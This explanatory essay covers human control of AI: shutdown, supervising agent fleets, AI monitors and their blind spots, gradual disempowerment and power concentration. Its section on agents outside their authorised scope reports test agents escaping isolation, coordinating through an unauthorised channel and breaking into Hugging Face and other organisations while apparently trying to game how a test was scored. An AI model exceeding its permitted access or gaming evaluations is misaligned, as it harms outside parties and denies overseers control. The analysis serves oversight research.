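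*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) may offer part of an answer. It requires systems to behave well towards shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different ones. A city could use the same idea to let several people stop its system, while requiring a public council vote to change the system's goals. Someone would still have to choose the circumstances, and the system would have to recognise them. The power to stop the system would also need limits. If the city could no longer pay benefits without it, anyone able to switch it off could threaten every claimant.

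## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can check

Officials can use a stop button only if they learn in time that something is wrong. Learning this in time is harder with AI agents than with a system that gives one answer at a time. Suppose the benefits office replaces its decision software with 200 agents like the one described earlier. An agent could stop a man's payments and write to his landlord before an official looked at his case.

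Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If an agent misreads the date on the clinic's letter and enters the wrong date in the man's record, every later step can be correct according to the record, and an official who checks only the last step will find nothing wrong.

### How many people full review would take

If each of the 200 agents takes 30 consequential actions a day, such as changing a payment or writing to someone outside the office, together they take 6,000. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each action can check 160 in eight hours, so checking them all would take about 38 reviewers. The agents would also have to wait for approval before each action, so the office would lose most of the speed it bought them for.

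Suppose the office instead uses software to flag the 5% of actions that look most risky. That leaves 300 to check, which two people can do. But if 1% of the other 5,700 actions are harmful, 57 harmful actions go through every day. The reviewers can't prevent this by being more careful, because they never see those actions.

A third reviewer could check 160 of the unflagged actions at random. She would find one or two harmful ones on an average day, and none on only about one day in five. She would stop very few of the 57, but within a week the office would learn that its flags were missing a lot, which would help it judge whether the agents should be doing this work.

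### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance on this problem in January 2026. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It recommends that people set limits in advance, approve only the most important steps, and rely on automated monitoring for the rest. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. In May, IMDA published a revised version with feedback from more than 60 companies and examples of what some of them do.

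The arrangement starts with a mandate, which states an agent's purpose and how much it may decide for itself. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

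A mandate can fail because the agent interprets it differently from the people who wrote it. In a trial by Google and Singaporean agencies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers checked whether it would leave out irrelevant personal details, and in a significant number of cases it included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed it had to pass on everything it received.

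Permissions are more reliable than instructions because they don't depend on how the agent interprets them. IMDA advises giving an agent access only to the tools and data it needs, and blocking a forbidden tool rather than telling the agent not to use it. The data company Terminal 3 has a payroll agent that never sees salaries or bank details. Hardware blocks any transfer above a limit that the personnel director sets each month.

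But permissions only limit the kinds of action an agent can take. A benefits agent has to be able to stop payments, so it can stop the wrong person's payments without exceeding its permissions. IMDA acknowledges that current systems for managing permissions are mostly designed for one user with fixed rights. They don't work well when an agent works for several people with different rights, or creates other agents to help it.

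### Approval, logs and stopping

IMDA recommends that a person approve any irreversible or high-stakes step, such as making a payment or deleting data. This safeguard depends on classifying the steps correctly. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and has someone audit some of them every two weeks. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but can't undo the disclosure of confidential files that person may have read in the two weeks before an audit.

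Requiring approval also brings back the problems of reviewing decisions one at a time, including automation bias. If agents ask too often, people stop reading the requests. GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, reduced the burden on its developers by letting coding agents run some commands without approval in an isolated environment. This is sensible, but safety then depends more on the environment staying isolated.

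In its May revision, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override agents and how quickly they respond, because few overrides or very fast responses may mean people are approving everything. These figures are easy to misread. If agents are wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of their actions, and so does someone who rejects 1% at random. To tell the two reviewers apart, the organisation would need to know which actions were wrong.

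Logs of what agents did help people investigate afterwards, and a claimant contesting a decision would need them. IMDA wants records of failures that nobody can delete. Logs are less useful for preventing harm, since IMDA admits that organisations struggle to find meaningful information in so many logs, especially in real time.

The last part is a way to stop the agent. IMDA recommends halting an agent after a serious alert until someone has looked into it, and refusing actions by default when no supervisor can be reached. An office that depends on its agents can do this and keep paying people only if its staff can still make the payments by hand, and IMDA warns that staff may no longer know how to do such critical work.

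### Software developers and their agents

Programmers have used agents heavily for longer than people in most other professions, and they keep detailed records. When a developer proposes a change to a program, known as a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

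Ten months later the company had roughly reached its target, and about 90% of pull requests carried a label saying that AI had written them. The total number was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times. This is what happened to review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
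| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers were doing more careful reviewing by the end of the period, but it covered a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end. People commented on about 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310. The number that no human reviewed at all rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

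Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. After the target was set, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. All changes got less review because there were so many more of them.

So far as He and colleagues could tell, the code didn't suddenly get worse. Developers were no more likely to reverse earlier changes, or to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix rather than a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the mistakes, or much of the earlier human review had achieved little. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. The measures also don't show whether anyone at the company still understands the code, which matters if people need to change it later. The company was also unusually enthusiastic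 about AI, so others may see smaller gains in output.

Open-source projects provide less detailed evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%.

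Part of the difference in that last figure comes from who those people are and how they work, since only about half of their pull requests had received a review in early 2024, before such agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Newcomers and others with no ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the pattern was reversed for work done without AI. Developers may have read the code themselves before submitting it, which neither study would count as review, but a newcomer who doesn't know a project well is a poor substitute for a reviewer who does.

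### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they had also accessed other outside systems.

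The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI could have noticed the behaviour much earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which cites the company's own account, it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. A better monitor would not have been enough if nobody responded to its warnings.

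The number of agents made supervision harder still. The research organisation METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. At a minute per item, one person would need 146 working days to read them all. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the previous two months.

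The agents seem to have been pursuing their task. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, while METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It still broke into a company, which shows why an agent's mandate needs to cover the means it may use as well as its goals.

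Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of these tests took place in April, up to about three months before the disclosure. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. That month, as OpenAI paused some of its training, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed United States government websites during the summer.

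The incidents at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached came from tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would exceed its authority. But they happened at companies that know these models better than any customer does. A city that buys agents will probably have fewer people who can recognise the warning signs.

### Whether AI monitors extend human control

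Other AI systems can watch the thousands of actions that people can't. IMDA recommends using agents to monitor agents, and the case for it is strong. Suppose 60 of the benefits office's 6,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 54 harmful actions and about 119 harmless ones. One reviewer could check nearly all of these in a day, and only 6 harmful actions would go through unflagged.

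The reviewer still has to recognise the harmful actions among the flagged ones. If she catches only 40% of them, like the official in the earlier example, she will stop about 22 and let 32 through. The office could prevent more harm by having the monitor block everything it flags. But then the monitor would also block about 119 harmless actions a day, including some people's rent payments. Claimants would be subject to a second system that can interfere in their lives, and would need a way to contest its actions too.

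An automated monitor that only pauses an action until a person decides whether to allow it leaves more control with people than one that approves or cancels actions itself. The pause still needs a time limit, because a family waiting for money can't tell an indefinite pause from a refusal.

Someone also has to check the actions that the monitor doesn't flag. With 6 harmful actions among about 5,800 unflagged ones each day, a reviewer who checked 160 a day at random would find a harmful one about every six days. That is enough to reveal over a few weeks that a monitor has become much worse, but far too slow to prevent the harm. Random checks may also be the only way to discover blind spots that the monitor shares with the agents, which are likely if the same model runs both. A monitor that watches each agent separately could also miss a plan that hundreds of them made together.

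Automated monitoring tends to replace some human checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review rose as human review fell, and towards the end the company began letting some changes through on an AI's approval. This may have been a reasonable use of people's time, but the company's measure of success counted only completed changes, so it didn't show that people were examining less of the code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for human review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

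OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable monitor but wasn't relying on it where its models were most dangerous. The company now plans to monitor more of its agents' reasoning and to centralise its response to incidents. The second change may matter more, because OpenAI had failed to act on the warnings it had.

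AI monitors can extend human control if people decide what the monitors look for, regularly measure what they miss, and have the time and authority to act on their warnings. An opinion piece in digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, argues that organisations should have to document that they have control, not merely that a person is present, and that not using AI is sometimes the most responsible choice. For the benefits office, documenting control would mean showing how many harmful actions its monitor misses and how quickly someone responds to its alerts. If the office lacks the staff to measure this, it could let the agents gather evidence and draft letters while officials decide whose payments to stop.

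## Losing collective control, to no one or to a few

The people of a country could lose control of where it was heading even if every office and company in it supervised its AI agents well. Each system would do what its operator wanted, and the operator could stop it at any time, but nobody would control the combined effect of all the systems.

Imagine two delivery companies of equal size. One keeps managers who approve its routes, prices and hiring, and grows by 5% a year. The other leaves these decisions to AI and grows by 15%. After 20 years, the second company has about 86% of their combined business, so AI makes most of the decisions even though no system has disobeyed anyone. The first company's owners chose to keep people in charge, but their choice affects a smaller share of the combined business each year.

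In that example nobody decides the overall result. A small group could also take control of a society by directing obedient AI systems.

### Why governments and companies have needed people

*Position* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence that doesn't require any AI system to rebel. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, but also because governments and companies have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and obey. This need gave people some leverage even where they had few rights, and AI could reduce that leverage by doing what institutions need people for.

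Workers have leverage because they can strike or leave, and because their wages make them customers. A strike doesn't threaten a company that can run without the strikers. If many people lose their wages, companies have less reason to make what those people want.

States depend on people for money. If a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by a fifth of all workers costs it 10% of its revenue while it lasts. If taxes on wages provide only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs it 1%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. It might also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

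Governments respect election results partly because ignoring them can lead to strikes, unpaid taxes and mutinies. Without those dangers, people could still vote, but whether the result was respected would depend more on the goodwill of whoever held office.

Some writers compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil money give their citizens little say, and call the AI version the "intelligence curse". Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries, schools and police. AI could do that work too, so it could take away more of people's leverage than oil did.

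Culture has also depended on people, because songs, jokes and beliefs spread only if people pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce much of what people read and watch, and that some of it will exploit human weaknesses. Culture shapes what people demand from governments and employers, so these changes would affect collective control. AI can already shift opinions more than expert debaters can, at least in a short conversation.

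A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. When profits replace wages, the owners of AI companies have more to spend on lobbying and workers have less. A government that depends on revenue from those profits has a reason to remove obstacles to automation. If the government can also use AI to influence what people believe, they will find it harder to organise against the changes.

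*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a reason institutions might deliberately remove people from decisions. Once AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and an institution seeking efficiency will remove it. Governments often neglect serious problems that attract little attention, and the usual remedy, helping officials choose better priorities, fails if the institution is saving money by doing without the officials. The argument is plausible, since the benefits office bought its AI system to save its officials' time, but it doesn't show how often institutions would go this far.

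### Whether people would resist

The most detailed criticism comes from the philosopher Jedlička (2026). *Why do we need social singularity?* examines gradual disempowerment and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in them hardly react, although people have often organised against new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

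Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than these earlier revolts because many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also argues that a prediction can change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI will take power from people could instead provoke them to prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for cases where the expectation of very advanced AI causes a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology.

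Countries also won't all take the same path. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

This is a convincing case against a smooth slide into powerlessness, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites didn't keep power looms out of England. Striking writers have leverage because studios still need them, and they would have much less if they waited to strike until studios no longer needed them. Jedlička accepts that a government might crush a revolt and come out stronger. He also thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that people might lose control for good.

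It would be hard to tell whether people were about to resist. In the threshold models that Jedlička cites, each person joins a protest once enough others have. Suppose one of 100 workers will strike alone, another will join once one person is striking, another once two are, and so on. All 100 end up on strike. But if the worker who was waiting for one striker decides to wait for two, the strike stops at one person. A survey would find almost no difference between the two workforces. So if people seem to accept growing automation, that is poor evidence that they consent to it or will keep accepting it.

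### Whether owners and voters would act in time

Another objection is that people have plenty of time to protect themselves. AI companies have human shareholders, who can dismiss a chief executive or replace a system that no longer serves them. They could use AI advisers to find out what was going on. Other citizens could own part of these companies through pension funds, or tax the profits and share out the money. A large majority of voters can usually get a law passed if they care enough, and for now they still have all their leverage.

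*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a narrower version of this objection. It accepts that people whose work has lost its economic value may also lose political influence, but finds little reason to think that everyone would. As long as AI systems do what their developers intend, it argues, it is hard to see how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies could lose power. On this view, the likely result is rule by a small number of owners, executives and officials.

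Defenders of the original argument can reply that leaders have less freedom than they seem to. The shareholders of the slower delivery company could replace its managers as often as they liked, but they couldn't keep people in charge and still keep up with their rival. A president in an arms race may face the same choice. Checking that an AI adviser is trustworthy also takes time, and a competitor who skips the check moves faster. Leaders would keep their titles and wealth, but competition would increasingly determine their decisions.

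That reply shows that a leader acting alone may be powerless, but leaders can act together. The two delivery companies could ask for a law requiring both to keep human managers, so that neither would lose business to the other by keeping them. A foreign company could still undercut them, unless its government passed the same law or the two companies' government restricted its access to the market. Whether people keep collective control therefore depends a good deal on whether they can agree on common rules while governments and employers still need people.

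How much power people keep also depends on what they ask for. A generous income from the state would protect them from poverty, but if the state no longer needed them and could stop the payments, they would depend on its goodwill. Shares in AI companies would give people somewhat more power, as long as courts protected their ownership and enough people held voting shares to affect what the companies did.

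### What researchers could measure

Nobody has yet shown that a society is losing control in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude and connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. If people working with AI produced results that departed from human values but still outcompeted people working alone, a growing share of important work would serve the wrong ends. The researchers distinguish this from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their data could not reveal a structural loss, because a chatbot might give people sound advice even as employers gradually stopped needing them.

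*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, even within the armed forces. The paper recommends studies that track human influence over time, in the hope of detecting a decline before the worst effects. It also repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: finding out when AI adds to people's abilities and when it displaces their influence, whether there are tipping points, and which countermeasures work.

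*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets conditions for a mathematical measure of power when a person relies on an AI adviser. The adviser must have zero power if its messages change nothing. If the person always does what it recommends, it must have as much power as if it acted directly. The measure must capture someone's ability to change outcomes, so a person who becomes richer by luck has not become more powerful. It must also use the person's actual preferences, not an average over all the preferences they might have had.

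The loss of power is the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what happens. Suppose a woman could have reached a life worth 80 by her own standards, but after ten years of following an AI adviser she has one worth 65. She has lost 15. She might now be happy because the adviser has also changed her standards, but the measure uses her original ones. It can therefore count losses that people don't complain about because their values have changed. However, it would also count a loss if she had changed her mind for good reasons. Loss of power is even harder to measure for a society, because its members want different things.

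Simpler figures could still be useful. Researchers could track:

- the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages;
- how often a government changes course when a large majority wants it to;
- how many people have to cooperate before an official order takes effect;
- how long hospitals, payments and food supplies could continue without AI.

The uneven spread of AI that Jedlička describes would let researchers compare similar regions that adopted it at different times. They would have to account for other causes, such as an ageing population, which also reduces the share of revenue from wages. None of these figures has an obvious danger level, so people might agree that a decline was serious only after they had lost the means to reverse it.

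### How few people a ruler would need

Even a dictator needs many people to carry out orders. In the earlier example, the mayor tells a fully obedient AI system to delay claims from districts that voted against her. Without AI, she might have needed 200 officials to do this. If each had a 2% chance of refusing and telling a journalist, the chance that nobody did so would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. With an AI system and five people to run it, that chance would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

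Real officials don't decide independently. They may all keep quiet if they fear the mayor, or all speak out once one of them does, and many officials in history have carried out terrible orders. Still, a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer chances of being stopped. The same is true of a company that can now use AI to build something its engineers might have refused to build.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes a slow concentration of power from a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. It argues that a coup is more worrying because power would end up in even fewer hands. The slow process could also make a coup easier, since a government that had automated its army and civil service to save money would have removed many of the people who could block one.

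A leader who seized power this way would have to trust the AI system she used. With few people left who could check the system, she would have trouble noticing if it stopped obeying her. A few people could therefore take control from society and later lose it themselves, leaving no one in control.

### Who steers "runaway" AI

Some critics think talk of AI escaping human control hides the people who already control it. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, sort views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it is neutral between values. People who think it is both controllable and neutral see it as a tool that can serve any purpose. Determinists think it is neutral but uncontrollable, and expect it to develop by its own logic. Substantialists think it carries values of its own and can't be controlled.

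Hipólito and Podosky defend the remaining combination, that people can control AI and that it carries the values of those who do. They associate this view with critical theory, a tradition that looks for the interests behind social arrangements. On this view, AI may still threaten human existence, but the threat comes from powerful actors whose motives may not match the public interest.

This correction is useful when a company describes job losses or surveillance as something "AI" is doing. It also partly fits the attack on Hugging Face, since people at OpenAI chose to run the test that led to it. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack. Powerful interests can steer AI development and still fail to control a particular system.

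AI companies themselves warn about concentrated power. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), promised that the company would resist the consolidation of power in the hands of the few. He wrote that AI companies alone should not make the key decisions about AI, and that "democratic processes" should play a part. He also said that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience. But he didn't name a process for the public to make any of these decisions, or say who would decide on such a trade. That leaves the choice with OpenAI for now, although Altman promised to be open about any changes to its principles.

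In August Sam Altman told an interviewer that frightened people might give up "a lot of liberty for safety", and so let a handful of companies or people control AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for more government regulation. But an elected parliament makes laws democratically, so regulation can't simply be the opposite of what Altman says he wants.

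OpenAI and Anthropic both keep control of their best systems, whatever they say about sharing power. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI keeps its most powerful models to itself but released two others in 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Anthropic had released none by August 2026, and it had refused in July to endorse them. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release more open-weight models, but they have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run these models.

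### Depending on one supplier

A supplier can have a great deal of power without seizing it if its customers can't easily leave. Suppose a city pays €2 million a year for the system its benefits office uses, and moving to another supplier would cost €5 million in new software, training and delays. Over a five-year contract, the present supplier could raise its price by almost €1 million a year before it became cheaper for the city to leave. The supplier could also change how the system treats claimants, and the city might accept that to avoid the cost of switching.

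These costs can keep a system in place even if it was never the best one. Jedlička gives the example of railways. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Once tracks, trains and habits fit a standard, people rarely change it. The town office that redesigned its forms around AI translation was in a similar position.

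A country has a harder time holding a foreign supplier to account, since the supplier answers to another government or to none. Hamilton criticises the legal writer Jamie Susskind for mostly leaving aside global regulation. Susskind thinks differing national rules place an extra burden on international technology companies, but Hamilton replies that such rules give those companies great freedom, because they can operate from places a country's law doesn't reach. He draws on republican philosophers who argue that states, like individuals, need protection from domination. If a foreign company can switch off a country's hospitals, its citizens are subject to a power they can't influence by voting.

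Both may be right, depending on the size of the country. A large market such as the European Union can make a company comply by threatening to exclude it. A small country that depends on the company's system can't make that threat, because it would suffer more than the company would.

A real ability to leave would change this. The city could keep its records in a format that other systems can read, and pay a second supplier to handle one district. It could also run that district without either supplier for a week each year, to find out whether it still can. A second supplier is little help if both suppliers' products use the same underlying model. An open-weight model on the city's own computers gives better protection because its maker can't withdraw it, but the city would need people to maintain it.

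### Institutions built on distrust

Leaving a supplier gives a city more say over its system, but it doesn't settle who within the city should have that say. If elected bodies set the system's aims, residents keep a share in making the rules. But elected officials can still misuse the system, as the mayor did when she delayed her opponents' claims, and elections are a slow way to stop them.

Democracies deal with this partly by assuming that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called it a paradox that people can trust democratic institutions because distrust is built into them. The legal scholar Johann Laux applies this idea of "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI. An authority would have to justify its use of a system and show that its overseers are competent. Overseers would have limited terms and powers, and would decide in groups.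 People could challenge bad decisions in court, and the whole arrangement would be public.

These safeguards can conflict. Replacing auditors regularly makes it harder for an AI company to win them over, but new auditors know less about its systems. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He also thinks competition between oversight bodies could keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. That seems right if the bodies compete to find faults, but AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer the ones who find the fewest.

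Group decisions help only if the group is large enough and its members don't all tend to make the same mistakes. The AI Act usually requires two people to confirm a face match, but Laux points out that two are too few to gain much from combining their judgements. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks or disappears if all three have read the same AI recommendation, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

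Dividing powers is the most direct protection against a takeover by a few. The council could set the system's aims, the mayor could run it, and a court could halt it. Changing how it treats claims might also require signatures from 30 officials in different departments. If each had a 2% chance of exposing an abuse, the chance that all 30 would stay silent would be about 55%, compared with about 90% for five people. This restores some of the protection that the 200 officials used to provide, but it slows decisions.

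None of this does much about the drift in which people lose leverage without anyone taking power. A city with excellent checks would still be under pressure from cities that ran more cheaply without them. Its residents could keep the checks only by accepting the cost or persuading the other cities to adopt them too. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the drift but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

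### Spreading AI and restraining it

Altman favours putting very capable AI in the hands of as many people as possible. This would help against domination, because claimants could use AI to contest the benefits office's decisions, small companies could compete with large ones, and a would-be ruler would face opponents with similar tools. But a system's maker can still retrain it, so access doesn't give people control over it. Access wouldn't restore people's value as workers either, since an employer with the same AI would need them no more than before.

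Open-weight models give users more real control, but dispersing AI also makes it harder to restrain. If each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of causing serious harm with it, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5% with five organisations and over 99% with 500. If the model's maker finds a fault after releasing it, nobody can recall the copies. An agreement to stop using the model would need everyone who has a copy to comply.

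The calculation leaves out the harm that the five could do by acting together, and the good that the other 495 could do. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in software. The case for spreading most systems is strong. A translation model in 500 offices, for example, threatens hardly anyone and makes each office harder to exploit. The case is much weaker for a model that could help someone create a new disease, because one misuse could kill people everywhere. Altman himself uses this example and proposes society-wide defences, such as treatments that work against many diseases, but these would have to exist before the model spread.

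Spreading AI across many companies can speed up the gradual loss of human control, because companies with equally good AI are under more pressure to remove the people who slow them down. A single company with no rivals could keep those people, although it would have less reason to listen to anyone.

A society can avoid part of this conflict by dividing authority over an AI system without distributing copies of it. One secure data centre could hold the system while a council sets its aims, auditors from several institutions read its logs, and a court can order its operators to stop it. The operators would still have physical control and might ignore the court. They are less likely to do so if they depend on others for electricity, chips and staff, and if the police would enforce the order. AI could weaken these kinds of dependence, so the institutions would have to be working before anyone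 ran a system that could replace the people who enforce their decisions.

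## Limits on AI capability and on what may be handed over

If institutions need time to prepare for very capable AI, someone has to delay it until they are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a way to do this in the autumn of 2026. Under both proposals, a company would build a more capable model only if people could still monitor, correct and stop it.

That would restrict what AI can do. People could also restrict what they let AI decide, however capable it is. Executives at rival companies argued publicly about this second kind of limit in November 2026. All of them said people must stay in control, but some doubted that the others meant it.

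### The dispute over a "handover"

Early in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they had to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" in return. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

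Three days later, Axios reported on the view they were apparently opposing. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with the company's head, Dario Amodei. These employees supposedly believed that people will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and should not fight to keep that authority.

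Anthropic disputed this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thought it was good. Ball works for a competitor, and people can expect a handover without wanting one, so his remark is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe.

Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning government over to AI "a terrible idea". Supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". By the same reasoning, the benefits office's faultless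 record doesn't entitle it to rule the claimants.

He then distinguished government by AI from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view of automating tasks mixed. Automation could save many lives, but he saw reasons to limit it where AI builds its own successors or destroys jobs too quickly, and he thought people might want to keep some activities for themselves.

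Amodei's distinction is much like the one between delegation and handover, but his examples are easy ones, such as designing a drug, which doesn't involve governing a country. Deciding one benefit claim is also a task, but a system that decides all of them settles much of what the law means. An office can reach that point by automating one more task each year, and Amodei's distinction gives no way to tell when it should stop.

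The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around, though he may not want this to happen. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He may have meant only that AI will do such work better. But some life-critical decisions, such as which patient a hospital treats first, depend on values as well as skill.

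### What the companies say and what they do

Amodei also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He said the companies sold similar products and held similar views on automating tasks, and if that is true, his own company deserves the same scrutiny.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress on the most capable ("frontier") models. It proposed that companies accept outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. But Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Anthropic released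 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In its filing for its stock market debut that month, the company told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Amodei says it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Scientific American reported that by the middle of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. According to the same filing, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September. People still direct the work, so this is consistent with Amodei's position, but it brings the company closer to what he warns against. Anthropic isn't unusual, since Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most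 of the code at the major AI companies.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, more than 100 employees would join the dozens who had already moved to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, as the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

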